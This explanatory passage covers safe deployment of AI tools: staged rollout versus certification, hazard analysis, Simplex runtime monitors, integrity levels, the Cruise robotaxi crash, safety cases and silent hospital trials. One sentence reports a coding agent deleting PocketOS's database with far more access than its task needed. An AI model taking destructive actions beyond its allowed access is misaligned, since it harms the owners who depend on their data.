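While a good tool is in a pilot, most people go without it. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the research organisation RAND estimated the effect of such a delay for self-driving cars. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares two of their scenarios for the United States. In the first, consumers can buy self-driving cars from 2020, when the cars are 10% safer than the average human driver. The cars become about 90% safer by 2035, account for 80% of all miles after 40 years, and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the second, regulators insist on nearly perfect cars, which arrive in 2040, account for 80% of miles after 30 years, and save 580,000 lives.

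In one comparison by Kalra and Groves, waiting to deploy self-driving cars led to 520,000 more deaths than deploying them earlier, an average of 26,000 for each year of delay. They ran 500 scenarios, and according to *The Enemy of Good*, their full report, waiting never led to fewer deaths in the long term. The number of deaths was about the same only if the cars could improve quickly without widespread use, which they considered implausible.

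That finding depends heavily on what they put into the model. As Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, explain, it does not predict how fast people will adopt the cars or how fast the cars will improve. Users supply those figures, and the model works out the deaths that follow. The headline scenario also takes it as given that the first cars are 10% safer, when RAND admits that nobody had an accepted way to check this. A consumer advocate whom Transport Topics' *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They're Perfected, Report Says* quotes called the promised reduction in deaths speculation. (Kalra's spouse ran a robotics start-up at the time, and RAND says this had no influence on the work.)

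The condition that seemed implausible in 2017 now looks more plausible. Waymo reports that its cars have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers in San Francisco, a result it reached with a national fleet of a few thousand cars. Waymo's measure differs from RAND's and the result covers only one city, but it suggests that developers can learn a great deal from a small deployment.

Kalra and Groves argued against waiting for near-perfect cars, which is different from deploying them in stages. Their early scenario is gradual, since the cars take four decades to reach 80% of miles. Kalra also warned that a public backlash after one crash could halt the whole industry, and thought the right time to deploy was probably somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. Still, the objection to waiting is a good argument against slow stages. If a gate stays closed for six months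 because a committee has not met, patients may die who would have lived, and their deaths will not appear in any incident report.

### Bystanders who never agreed

Driverless taxis affect cyclists and other road users who, unlike the passengers, have no say in the matter. *Mutual Benefit* (Goedicke, Chyi et al., 2024) argues that testing such cars on public roads is in effect an experiment on everyone they pass. It applies the principles of the Belmont Report, the basis of US rules for research on people. Respect for persons normally requires informed consent, beneficence requires researchers to keep risks low and ensure that the benefits justify them, and justice requires a fair distribution of risks and benefits. US research rules don't bind most of these companies, because their tests receive no federal funding, but the tests raise the same ethical problem.

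Emergency medicine also faces this problem, because an unconscious patient cannot agree to try a new treatment. US rules allow some of this research without individual consent if an ethics board approves it and the researchers consult the community beforehand and publish the results. Goedicke and colleagues think approval by public authorities can play a similar role for driverless cars if companies share their safety data. The authorities could then make an informed decision, and competitors could learn about dangers without having to encounter them first.

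An authority's decision is a reasonable substitute for the consent of the people at risk only if the authority represents them. San Francisco's mayor has had to ask the state of California to tighten its robotaxi rules, which suggests that a city can bear the risk without controlling the decision. A reduction in total deaths doesn't settle whether deployment is acceptable either. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) points out that a technology could reduce deaths overall while more cyclists die, and that society might reject that trade.

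The objection applies to any use of an unproven tool, and more strongly to a general release than to a staged one, because a general release exposes more people with less monitoring. But staging creates its own unfairness, because people near the first sites take the risk before the tool is improved for people elsewhere. A hospital can reduce this unfairness by telling patients on the pilot ward about the tool and keeping their ordinary checks in place.

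### Favourable sites and commercial pressure

The first site is rarely typical, because suppliers look for hospitals with keen staff and good records, and these are the ones that volunteer. Even a well-meant choice can mislead, such as starting the deterioration tool on a ward with unusually sick patients. A larger share of its alerts will be correct there than in the rest of the hospital, and the nurses may well like it. Such differences are often hard to see in published studies. According to *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, only 13 of the 43 recalled devices had a reported clinical study, and only two of those studies gave results by age group.

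The remedy is to pick the second and third sites because they differ from the first, perhaps a small rural hospital and one with many elderly patients. This makes early results look worse and costs more. If a company refuses, the evidence from its pilot covers only places like the pilot site.

Commercial pressure is harder to deal with. A company that has announced a launch date and hired staff will want to read ambiguous results as a pass, and it bears only part of the harm if it is wrong. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors' demand for faster launches may help explain the high recall rate among public companies, though they present this as a question for further research. If a gate has never stopped a product, the products may have been good or nobody may have been willing to say no, and an outsider cannot easily tell which.

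Written criteria help, especially if the person who applies them has no stake in the launch. Permission could also expire. Lee and colleagues propose clearances that lapse unless the manufacturer supplies confirming data, and Dai has suggested a five-year limit. Delay would then hurt the company instead of helping it. But regulators would have to be willing to withdraw a product that doctors already use, and they would face the same pressure later.

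### Full certification or release everywhere

Staging has two main rivals, and each is the better choice in some circumstances.

| Approach | Suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Full certification before any use | Tools whose first error could be a catastrophe, or that nobody could withdraw | Misses failures that only live use brings out |
| Staged deployment | Tools whose common faults show quickly and do limited harm each time | Delays the benefits; small stages miss rare faults and effects of scale |
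| Release everywhere at once | Urgent changes with little potential for harm, or changes that everyone must make together | A hidden fault reaches all users |

Releasing a change everywhere at once makes sense when a partial change is itself dangerous. A country that switches from driving on the left to driving on the right cannot do it street by street. If a hospital changes, one ward at a time, what a red light on a monitor means, nurses who move between wards could misread it. A fast release also makes sense when a security update would stop an attack that is already under way, although even then the company can try the update on its own machines first.

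Certification covers a product only as it was when tested. CrowdStrike puts each new Windows version of Falcon through a Microsoft certification programme, which tests it with the detection rules current at the time, but the rules that crashed it came later. Similarly, certifying a machine-learning model doesn't cover the versions its supplier produces by retraining it every few months.

Certification can also require much less testing than the word suggests. One paper states its main finding in its title: *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*. A stricter system could require a trial for every device, and this may be worth the delay for a tool that acts on its own. But a trial on patients is a limited form of live use, so strict certification tends to include a first stage of deployment.

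Some economists would rely more on lawsuits. Gans finds in another paper that rules that apply after harm has occurred, particularly liability, outperform restrictions imposed beforehand in many scenarios. Liability gives companies a reason to be careful without delaying good products. It works best when the victims know what happened to them, as Delta did. The family of a patient who died because a tool gave no warning may never learn that it should have given one.

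## Deciding what the tool may do and what takes over when it fails

It is easiest to limit a tool before its first trial, when no staff depend on it yet. The hospital should start by asking whether it needs AI at all. The US agency CISA, Australia's ACSC and seven other security agencies give operators of physical equipment the same advice in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). They recommend checking whether an established technology would do the job before buying a newer and more complex one. In an invented example, a company wants to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. It first sets its targets, including 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs, so it can judge any product against them, whether or not it uses AI.

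The hospital's alternative is a points score. A nurse adds points for an abnormal pulse, breathing rate or blood pressure, and calls a doctor if the total exceeds a fixed limit. Suppose that on the hospital's own records the points score catches 70% of deteriorating patients and the AI tool catches 80%, with the same number of false alarms. Among 20 deteriorating patients over ten days, the AI tool would catch about 16 and the points score about 14. Catching two more patients may well justify buying the tool, unless the nurses were already worried about them. If the two methods did equally well, the hospital should choose the points score, because a doctor can read its rules and object to them. Even if the AI tool performs better, the points score is still useful as a fallback.

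### Two ways to list hazards

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from the parts. A team lists each part of the system, how it could fail and what would follow. Many teams also score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of noticing it, and multiply the three scores. A few rows for the hospital tool, with invented scores, might look like this:

| Part | Failure | Effect | Severity × likelihood × difficulty |
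|---|---|---|---|
| Pulse sensor | Slips off and sends zero | The tool computes a very low risk | 9 × 6 × 3 = 162 |
| Bed list | Gives one patient's pulse to another | The tool misses a bleed | 9 × 3 × 9 = 243 |
| Model | Scores patients on beta-blockers too low | No warning for those patients | 9 × 5 × 9 = 405 |
| Ward network | Stops carrying warnings | No warnings on any ward | 10 × 2 × 4 = 80 |

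The products are a rough guide to what to fix first. The network failure ranks last even though it could affect every ward at once, so the team should review the most severe failures separately, whatever their product.

STPA, short for System-Theoretic Process Analysis, starts from the accidents the team wants to prevent. The team draws a diagram of who controls what and what information each controller receives. It then takes each control action and asks when that action would be unsafe. The *STPA Handbook* distinguishes four ways, shown here for a nurse's decision to call the emergency team:

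| How the action is unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody takes it when it is needed | A patient deteriorates and the nurse does not call |
| Someone takes it when it does harm | The nurse calls the team to a stable patient while another patient's heart has stopped |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The nurse calls 40 minutes after the warning |
| It ends too soon or goes on too long | The nurse cancels the call when the pulse briefly returns to normal |

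The team then looks for causes. A call might come 40 minutes late because the warning appeared during a shift change, and the nurse who was leaving assumed the next one would deal with it, while the next one assumed it was already done. An FMEA of the equipment would probably miss this because the equipment all worked. But an STPA team diagramming the whole ward may never consider what data a loose pulse sensor sends. The methods overlap, but a hospital has good reason to use both, and to repeat the STPA if it later lets the tool make the call itself.

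### Choosing the role

Once the hazards are listed, the hospital can decide whether the tool should inform, recommend, act unless someone stops it, or act alone. The choice depends on how bad a wrong output would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person would have time to step in. One product can have different roles for different outputs.

| Output | Harm if wrong | Can staff undo it? | Time to step in | Sensible first role |
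|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk score | A nurse checks the wrong patient first | Usually | Minutes to hours | Informs |
| Move to intensive care | Another patient loses a scarce bed | With difficulty | Hours | Recommends |
| Call to the emergency team | The team is away from other patients | Mostly | About a minute | Acts unless stopped |
| Change to a drug infusion | Blood pressure falls dangerously | Not always | A few minutes | Recommends |

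A person supervising the tool needs enough time to notice a problem, understand it and act. If a wrong infusion rate can cause serious harm in two minutes and a nurse needs four to reach the bed, the nurse may arrive too late to prevent it. In that case, the hospital can require approval for each change or build in a limit that works without anyone watching.

*On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) applies similar reasoning to safety requirements. An assistance system normally needs no formal reliability target if a human can always override it, but a nursing robot that gives medicine surely does. The exemption is lenient, since people often fail to notice when the system has made an error.

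*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) describes a more cautious design. The AI predicts how leaking hydrogen will spread and shows operators the result. A separate emergency shutdown system uses conventional logic and does not depend on that prediction, so a wrong prediction could not prevent a shutdown, though it could still send a worker into danger.

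### The December 2025 guidance

CISA, ACSC and their partners also favour restricted roles. They expect predictive models to work close to plant equipment and language models to stay mainly in business networks. They advise that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" because the models can fabricate plausible answers. Models have improved a great deal in the year since, but an operator would still need to show how rarely a model fabricates answers in its own plant.

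The agencies also want to limit the AI's access. The coding agent that deleted PocketOS's database had far more access than its task required. The agencies prefer a plant to send its readings out to a supplier's AI service rather than let the service log in to the plant's network to collect them. The service then has no standing connection to the equipment, so if it malfunctions or someone breaks into it, it has no direct route to the valves. This arrangement suits a tool that informs or recommends. A tool that adjusts valves needs some way in, and its owner has to restrict which commands can pass.

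CISA and its partners recommend keeping a human in the loop when AI actively controls equipment, since problems can escalate before operators become aware of them. This advice is the most likely to fail in practice, because people are poor at monitoring a tool that is nearly always right. The guidance also includes measures that depend less on vigilance. Operators should set thresholds for defaulting to non-AI systems, and every AI-enabled process should be able to revert to conventional automation or manual work. Emergency procedures should cover how to bypass or replace the AI, and supplier contracts should specify when the operator can disable AI features.

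The guidance is voluntary and contains no figures for the thresholds, so each plant must work out for itself how bad the AI's output has to get before something else takes over.

### The Simplex pattern

For machines, engineers have a well-established way to arrange that takeover. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, describe its three components: an untrusted controller that performs well but comes with no guarantee, a simple controller that engineers can trust, and a monitor that chooses between them. In a typical version they work as follows:

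1. The untrusted controller proposes a command, such as "speed up".
2. The monitor works out where the machine would be a moment later if it obeyed.
3. If the simple controller could still keep the machine safe from there, the monitor lets the command through.
4. If not, the monitor gives control to the simple controller.
5. Once the machine is well clear of danger, the monitor can hand control back.

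*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) gives the theory behind steps 2 and 3. A state is admissible if it breaks no safety limit. It is recoverable if the simple controller can keep the machine within those limits from then on. A car one metre from a wall at 60 mph is in an admissible state, because it has not hit anything, but no controller can stop it in time. The monitor therefore has to keep the machine in recoverable states, which are a smaller set than the admissible ones.

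In *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019), the simple controller of a small ground vehicle does nothing but brake as hard as possible. From speed v, with maximum deceleration a, it needs a distance of

v² / (2a).

A vehicle travelling at 2 metres per second and braking at 2 metres per second squared needs 1 metre to stop. But waiting until an obstacle is exactly 1 metre away to take over from the untrusted controller could be too late, because the vehicle keeps moving between the monitor's checks. If the monitor checks ten times a second and the controller can accelerate as hard as the vehicle can brake, the vehicle could travel 0.21 metres and reach 2.2 metres per second by the next check. It would then need another 1.21 metres to stop. The monitor should therefore take over if the nearest fixed obstacle is less than 1.42 metres away.

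Nesti and colleagues tested the pattern on a balancing pendulum and a rover with a camera and a laser scanner. They ran the AI and the safety functions on the same chip but kept them strictly separate, so a crash or a late output from the AI could not stop the monitor. In both systems, the fallback prevented faults caused by the learned component. A pendulum and a rover are far simpler than a hospital or a chemical plant, so this is mainly evidence that the mechanism works.

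With this pattern, engineers have to prove that the monitor and the simple controller are safe, rather than the learned model. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) notes that the untrusted controller can even be a human pilot. But the monitor and the simple controller have to work every time. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the guarantee fails if an operating system fault crashes either of them. It also fails if the monitor relies on the same faulty sensor as the AI.

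The monitor is also difficult to tune. If it switches too readily, the better controller is used less than it could be, and frequent switching back and forth can itself make a machine unstable. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) proposes blending the two controllers' commands to avoid a sudden jump.

If the hospital let its tool adjust a drug infusion, the simple controller could be a fixed rate prescribed by a doctor, and the monitor could enforce limits on the dose and on how fast it changes. However, nobody can calculate a patient's response to a drug the way engineers calculate braking distance. Two people with the same blood pressure can respond very differently to the same drug, so the limits need wide margins. A tool that only gives warnings doesn't need a switch to a backup, because the points score can run alongside it all the time.

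Engineers originally developed Simplex to test new controllers safely on live systems, so it suits staged deployment well. The monitor's limits can start tight and widen as evidence accumulates, and the number of times it intervenes shows how often the new controller would have caused trouble.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A monitor can also check whether the tool is receiving inputs it was built for. Ordinary code can enforce the limits that are easy to write down. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that inspects photographs of welds. Its operating domain, the conditions its owner approves it for, allows a rotation of up to 30 degrees either way and a shift of up to 5 millimetres. The hospital's monitor might reject data from patients under 18 and readings more than an hour old.

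An input can be unfamiliar even within these limits. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a car that recognises traffic signs in Europe. A rare European sign is inside the car's operating domain, unlike a Chinese sign, but the car may still fail to recognise it if the training data contained only a few pictures of it.

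Detectors for such cases usually score how unusual an input is and flag it if the score exceeds a threshold. They can miss unfamiliar inputs or wrongly flag familiar ones. Suppose 10 of the hospital's 1,000 assessments involve a patient unlike any in the training data. A detector that catches 90% of unfamiliar patients and wrongly flags 5% of familiar ones will flag 9 of these 10, along with about 50 familiar patients. With a higher threshold, it might wrongly flag 1% of familiar patients but catch 60% of unfamiliar ones. It would then flag about 10 familiar patients and miss 4 unfamiliar ones.

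The better threshold depends on the fallback. Fifty false flags in ten days are acceptable when a flag has a nurse examine the patient, but when a flag makes a car stop in fast traffic, each false one creates a new hazard.

The miss rate is also harder to measure than the false-flag rate. Staff can count false flags on ordinary patients, but testers can measure misses only on the unfamiliar cases they managed to collect or invent. Even when an input is familiar, the tool can give a wrong answer. The patient on beta-blockers, for example, may have had ordinary readings.

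### Integrity levels

How reliable the fallback must be depends on the harm it has to prevent. IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). Each level limits how often a safety function may fail dangerously. The limit is per hour for functions that run continuously and per use for functions that are needed only occasionally.

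| Level | Failure probability per use | Dangerous failures per hour | Highest hourly rate, as one failure in |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10<sup>−2</sup> to 10<sup>−1</sup> | 10<sup>−6</sup> to 10<sup>−5</sup> | 11 years |
| SIL 2 | 10<sup>−3</sup> to 10<sup>−2</sup> | 10<sup>−7</sup> to 10<sup>−6</sup> | 114 years |
| SIL 3 | 10<sup>−4</sup> to 10<sup>−3</sup> | 10<sup>−8</sup> to 10<sup>−7</sup> | 1,140 years |
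| SIL 4 | 10<sup>−5</sup> to 10<sup>−4</sup> | 10<sup>−9</sup> to 10<sup>−8</sup> | 11,400 years |

On the Copenhagen Metro, door control is SIL 3 and the interlocking, which keeps trains off conflicting routes, is SIL 4. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues, who all work for the train maker Alstom, report that railways do not use AI for such functions. Developers typically aim for 80% to 99% accuracy in their models, far below what the strict levels require. The hospital tool misses 20% of deteriorating patients, so as a safety function it would not even reach SIL 1.

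A tool's accuracy is different from its failure rate. A camera system that takes ten pictures a second and gets 1% of them wrong makes 360 errors an hour, but most do no harm because the car has many other pictures of the same pedestrian. Those pictures help only if the errors are largely independent, and a pedestrian's unusual coat may cause an error in every picture. Proving a very low failure rate by testing alone also takes an impractical amount of failure-free operation.

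Makers of ordinary safety software face the same problem with testing and get around it by following strict development methods. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) explains that these methods work badly for learned models, because the design determines how a model learns but not what it learns.

A system with a learned component can still meet a strict target if something else provides the reliability, as the conventional shutdown system does in the hydrogen design. Combining two weak safeguards can also make a stronger one. If the AI tool misses 20% of deteriorating patients and the points score misses 30%, together they would miss only 6%, provided their misses were independent. But both use the pulse, so they will often miss the same patients.

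The standard, IEC 61508, is being revised. According to Analog Devices' *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, the 2010 edition recommends against AI above SIL 1. Voting on the first part of a third edition closed on 13 November 2026 (IEC, 2026), and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* expects publication in early 2027. The draft scope in BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* allows AI that developers can fully build and review with existing methods. It also allows AI that they can only partly review this way, if they meet extra requirements in a companion document, ISO/IEC TS 22440, one part of which was still a committee draft in April 2026. It excludes AI that existing methods cannot handle.

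Lundteigen (2026) recalls in *Functional Safety* that when programmable controllers arrived in the 1980s, many engineers doubted they belonged in safety systems. They found software less transparent than wired relays and feared its faults could stay hidden for years. Engineers have since found acceptable ways to use software in these systems. They may do the same for learned models, but Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, still called verifying such components an open question.

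### The Cruise crash

A reliable fallback can still be the wrong one. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, was crossing a San Francisco intersection beside a Nissan with a human driver. The Nissan hit a woman who had crossed against the signal and was stuck in its lane, and she ended up in front of the Cruise car. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs what happened next from an investigation that Cruise commissioned.

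| Seconds after the Cruise car hit her | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The car is moving at 18.6 mph; its software wrongly registers a side impact |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car stops with her underneath |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect while the car is still moving |
| 5.8 | The software detects wheel slip and begins to slow the car |
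| 8.8 | The car comes to rest |

The car dragged her about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with severe injuries, according to *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024). The car might have dragged her up to 100 feet if her trapped body had not caused wheel slip.

The car's fallback was to pull over. The industry calls the goal of such a fallback a "minimal risk condition", although Koopman notes that the official definition requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. The investigators found no hardware or software failure, so an FMEA that considered only broken parts could have missed this hazard. An STPA team would have had to ask when pulling over does harm, and a person under the car is a fairly obvious case. In Simplex terms, pulling over was safe only from some states, and the software did not establish that the car was in one of them,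 even though her legs were visible to one of its cameras throughout.

The car began moving again a twentieth of a second after it stopped, so nobody could have intervened. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, and Koopman argues that the car should have waited for them. He suspects that Cruise may have designed it to move quickly because earlier cars had drawn heavy criticism for blocking streets. That criticism was fair, because stopped cars can also cause harm. During the 2025 power cut, a Waymo car waiting for remote staff delayed an ambulance.

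A company therefore needs different fallbacks for different situations. After hitting something that might be a person, a car should stay still until someone has checked, even if it blocks the road. At a traffic light that has lost power, a long wait may be more dangerous than driving on. The hospital faces the same choice with drug infusions. A pump that stops at every fault could kill a patient whose blood pressure depends on the drug.

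### The safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It forces the hospital to connect its hazard list, the tool's role, the monitor and the fallback, and to show where the connections are weak. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), at the British consultancy Adelard, published templates for autonomous systems with learned components. Each template breaks a broad claim into smaller ones until evidence can support or refute them directly. It also lists "defeaters", which are reasons to doubt a claim. Part of the hospital's case might look like this:

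| Claim | Evidence | Defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The team has found the main hazards | FMEA and STPA records | No night nurse took part |
| The tool cannot change a prescription | Attempts on a test copy of the records all failed | The supplier may change the tool's account |
| Staff will notice if the tool stops | A drill with the network unplugged | A frozen screen looks like a quiet ward |
| Nurses reach deteriorating patients sooner | None yet | They may ignore the warnings |

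Writing down defeaters partly addresses the failure behind the Nimrod crash, where the people assessing the aircraft's safety had set out to show that it was safe. Once a doubt is written down, someone has to answer it or admit that it remains. This works only if reviewers are free to add doubts that the project's managers would rather not see.

Several documents set out what such a case should contain. UL 4600 covers driverless vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision. It first appeared in April 2020, and its third edition added trucks in March 2023, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* lists no later edition in its document history and describes the requirements as necessary but possibly not sufficient. Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs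 Publishes First AV Safety Standard* stresses that UL 4600 concerns the quality of the argument and is not a test. A company could therefore follow the standard and still have an unsafe car if its evidence is wrong.

ISO/PAS 8800 (ISO, 2024) connects AI development for road vehicles to the existing car safety standard, ISO 26262. It is a publicly available specification, which is less settled than a full international standard. AMLAS (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, February 2021) is guidance rather than a standard. It helps developers build the part of a safety case about the learned component, from its safety requirements and training data to its testing and deployment. AMLAS is the easiest of the three for a hospital to adapt, since the other two deal mainly with vehicles.

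Traditional safety cases assume that the system stays the same after approval. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the supplier of an AI model may update it outside the owner's control. The hospital's case should therefore name the exact version it covers, and staff should review the case whenever that version changes. The hospital has no evidence yet for the claim that nurses will reach patients sooner, and can get it only by trying the tool with real staff and patients.

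## Running the tool silently beside existing operations

The hospital can first test the tool on live data in a silent trial, with the outputs hidden from nurses and doctors. The trial can show whether the warnings would be worth reading, but not whether nurses will reach patients sooner. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, in context*, also call it a "silent evaluation" or "shadow trial". They think hospitals use silent trials too little, since the trials can also help them choose alert thresholds and check whether a tool is fair to local groups of patients.

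### Setting up the trial

The tool should read the same data through the same connections as it would on the wards. A cleaned copy of the data from the next morning would hide gaps and delays. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* (Yan, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto does this. The hospital installs the model in the system that will later deliver the predictions, but withholds the predictions during the trial.

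The hospital then freezes the model, the alert threshold and the code that prepares the data. For language-model agents, *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* lists changes to prompts, knowledge sources and permissions as further reasons to consider testing again. If the supplier replaces the model on day 60, the hospital has two short trials of different products and can't simply combine their results.

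Hiding the tool's outputs from clinical staff keeps its warnings from affecting outcomes, because staff can't act on them to prevent a collapse. A nurse who notices a patient's decline unaided can still prevent a collapse, so the hospital should count urgent treatments as well as collapses. A technician still needs access to the log to notice if new entries stop appearing.

The true outcomes must come from a source other than the tool. Staff could review patients' records without seeing the scores, but if they reviewed only patients with alerts, they would never find a miss. In 12,300 assessments, the tool would raise about 800 alerts and miss about 49 deteriorating patients among the other 11,500. A random sample of 1,000 from those 11,500 would contain about four misses, too few for a useful estimate of the miss rate. A better method is to count events that the hospital records for every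 patient, such as cardiac arrests, emergency calls and transfers to intensive care.

Recorded events need checking too. McMahon, Kluckert and colleagues (2026), in *From prediction to practice*, predicted which patients at University Hospital Zurich would miss an MRI appointment. They had to infer attendance from a log of status changes, and their first attempt had only 59% agreement with records they had checked by hand. Corrections raised the agreement to 99.7%. Other outcomes are partly a matter of opinion. *The silent trial*, which concerns a model for kidney obstruction, counted a kidney as obstructed if the patient had surgery, but the decision to operate also depends on the surgeon's judgement and the patient's wishes.

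The hospital also needs to know what its nurses notice without the tool. Suppose 246 patients deteriorate during the trial. The tool flags 197 of them in time, and according to the records, nurses called a doctor in time for 148. If 130 patients are in both groups, the tool could have helped at most the other 67 it flagged, whom the nurses caught late or not at all. It would also have raised about 600 false alarms, or about nine for each of those 67 patients. Whether the extra warnings justify the false alarms depends on how long an alert takes to check.

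*P-WIN deployment* compared a new tool that warns of critical deterioration in children's intensive care with the unit's existing warning tool. When the researchers set the new tool's threshold so that both raised the same number of alerts, it caught 61% of these events and the existing tool caught 39%. At the threshold the researchers had originally chosen, 4% of the new tool's alerts were correct, but it raised only 0.21 alerts per patient per day. The correct share was 11% to 12% when counted by admission instead of by alert, so a hospital should decide beforehand which it will count.

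Before the trial starts, the hospital writes down what would count as a pass. In Toronto, the clinical team makes this decision, which is sensible because its members will have to answer the alerts. The criteria for the deterioration tool might be:

| Question | The tool passes if |
|---|---|
| Does it get its data? | It scores at least 98% of eligible patients |
| Does it find the right patients? | The 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity lies above 70% |
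| Are the warnings early enough? | At least half of the correct ones come an hour or more ahead |
| Can nurses answer them? | More than 12 alerts arrive on at most one day in 20 |
| Does it add anything? | It finds at least 30 patients whom nurses caught late or missed |

The limit of 70% is the sensitivity of the simple points score, which the tool has to beat.

### How long the trial must last

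The sensitivity estimate usually takes longest, because it depends only on patients who deteriorate. To estimate a sensitivity p to within a margin d, with 95% confidence, a hospital needs about

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²

deteriorating patients. With p = 0.8 and d = 0.05, this gives 246. Since 2% of patients deteriorate, the tool must make 12,300 assessments, which takes 123 days at 100 a day. Halving the margin to 2.5 points would take four times as long, about 16 months. The same 123 days would give the specificity to within about 0.4 points, because there are so many stable patients.

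The pass criterion also affects how long the trial must run. If the tool's true sensitivity is 80% and the hospital requires the whole interval to lie above 70%, a trial with 246 events will pass the tool about 96% of the time. If the hospital requires 75%, the same tool will fail about half the time by chance. To give the tool a four-in-five chance of passing at 75%, the hospital would need about 500 events, which would take roughly eight months.

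The tool's performance is even harder to measure in small groups of patients. If one in ten deteriorating patients takes beta-blockers, the trial will include about 25 such patients, and the margin of error for this group will be about 16 percentage points either way. A hospital that wants to know within a year how well the tool works for them has to pool its results with other hospitals or rely on tests with stored records.

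These are minimum figures. The formula assumes that the events are independent, but a patient who deteriorates three times in one week adds less information than three separate patients. The hospital must also wait for the last outcomes, which takes a day if the tool predicts the next 24 hours but six months if it predicts death within six months. The calculation doesn't cover rare failures, which a trial of this size could easily miss.

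Some questions take much less time to answer. A broken data feed may show up on the first morning, and a few weeks are enough to get a reasonable idea of how many alerts the tool produces. The hospital can check these early and stop the trial if the tool is plainly not working, as long as it doesn't also stop early when the sensitivity happens to look good.

### What the log can and cannot show

The log is most useful for problems that an offline test with prepared data leaves out:

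| Problem | What staff might find in the log |
|---|---|
| Missing data | One ward's patients have no scores because its monitors are not connected |
| Late data | Correct warnings come 20 minutes ahead, not two hours as in the offline test |
| Too many alerts | The average is 6.5 a day, but 15 arrive on days with many operations |
| Distribution shift | Twice as many patients are over 80 as in the training records |

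Because the log contains every score, staff can also work out how a different threshold would have performed. Yan and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which one threshold produces about 49 alerts a month and catches 75% of cases, while another produces 7 and catches 19%. But if the hospital uses the same log to pick the best threshold and to estimate its sensitivity, the estimate will probably be too high. The hospital should check the new threshold on the following month's patients.

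A silent trial cannot show how people will respond to the tool. Nurses do not see its alarms, so they cannot grow tired of them or stop checking patients the tool did not flag. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories* therefore leaves usability and changes in clinicians' decisions to a later pilot. A silent trial also does not measure how the warnings would affect patients. *AI as an intervention* considers AI tools a treatment like any other, and researchers ideally measure a treatment's effect on patients in a randomised trial.

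### Three silent trials

The Zurich team ran such a randomised trial after its silent one. Two other groups also published silent trials in 2026. *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in Boston of a language-model agent that searches doctors' notes for six side effects of cancer immunotherapy. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* (Rigny, Biggart and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial at Great Ormond Street, a children's hospital in London, that used data from the first day of a heart patient's admission to predict whether the child would stay longer than three days.

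| | Zurich | Boston | London |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent trial | 13 months, 5,882 appointments | 3 months, 884 notes | 6 months, 1,052 admissions |
| Measure | AUC | F1 | Accuracy |
| On stored data | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| On live data | 0.61 | 0.72–0.79 | 0.78 |
| Reported changes to the model afterwards | None | None | None |

(F1 combines sensitivity and the share of correct alerts into one number between 0 and 1.)

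In Zurich, the patients and the records had both changed. Prostate scans rose from 2–3% of appointments in the training years to 5% during the silent trial. The model relied heavily on whether an appointment had a stated reason, and the share without one fell from about 13–15% for most of the training period to 5–6% by the later trial. McMahon and colleagues also used the silent trial to rehearse the whole process, from extracting the data to sending predictions to staff.

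They then used the same model to choose patients for reminder calls. Of the 274 high-risk patients whom staff tried to call, 21.9% missed their appointments, compared with 22.0% of 460 similar patients who got no call. Patients who answered were more likely to attend than those who didn't, but people who answer their phones may be more reliable anyway. Running the model silently could not have predicted this result, however long it continued, because staff made no calls during that stage.

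The model's ability to pick out patients who would miss appointments had also declined more than the small fall in AUC suggests. On stored data, 31% of the 20 highest-risk patients each week missed their appointments. In the later trial, which enrolled about 19 patients a week, only 22% of those who were not called missed theirs. The comparison is rough, but it is closer than the AUC to what the scheduling staff cared about.

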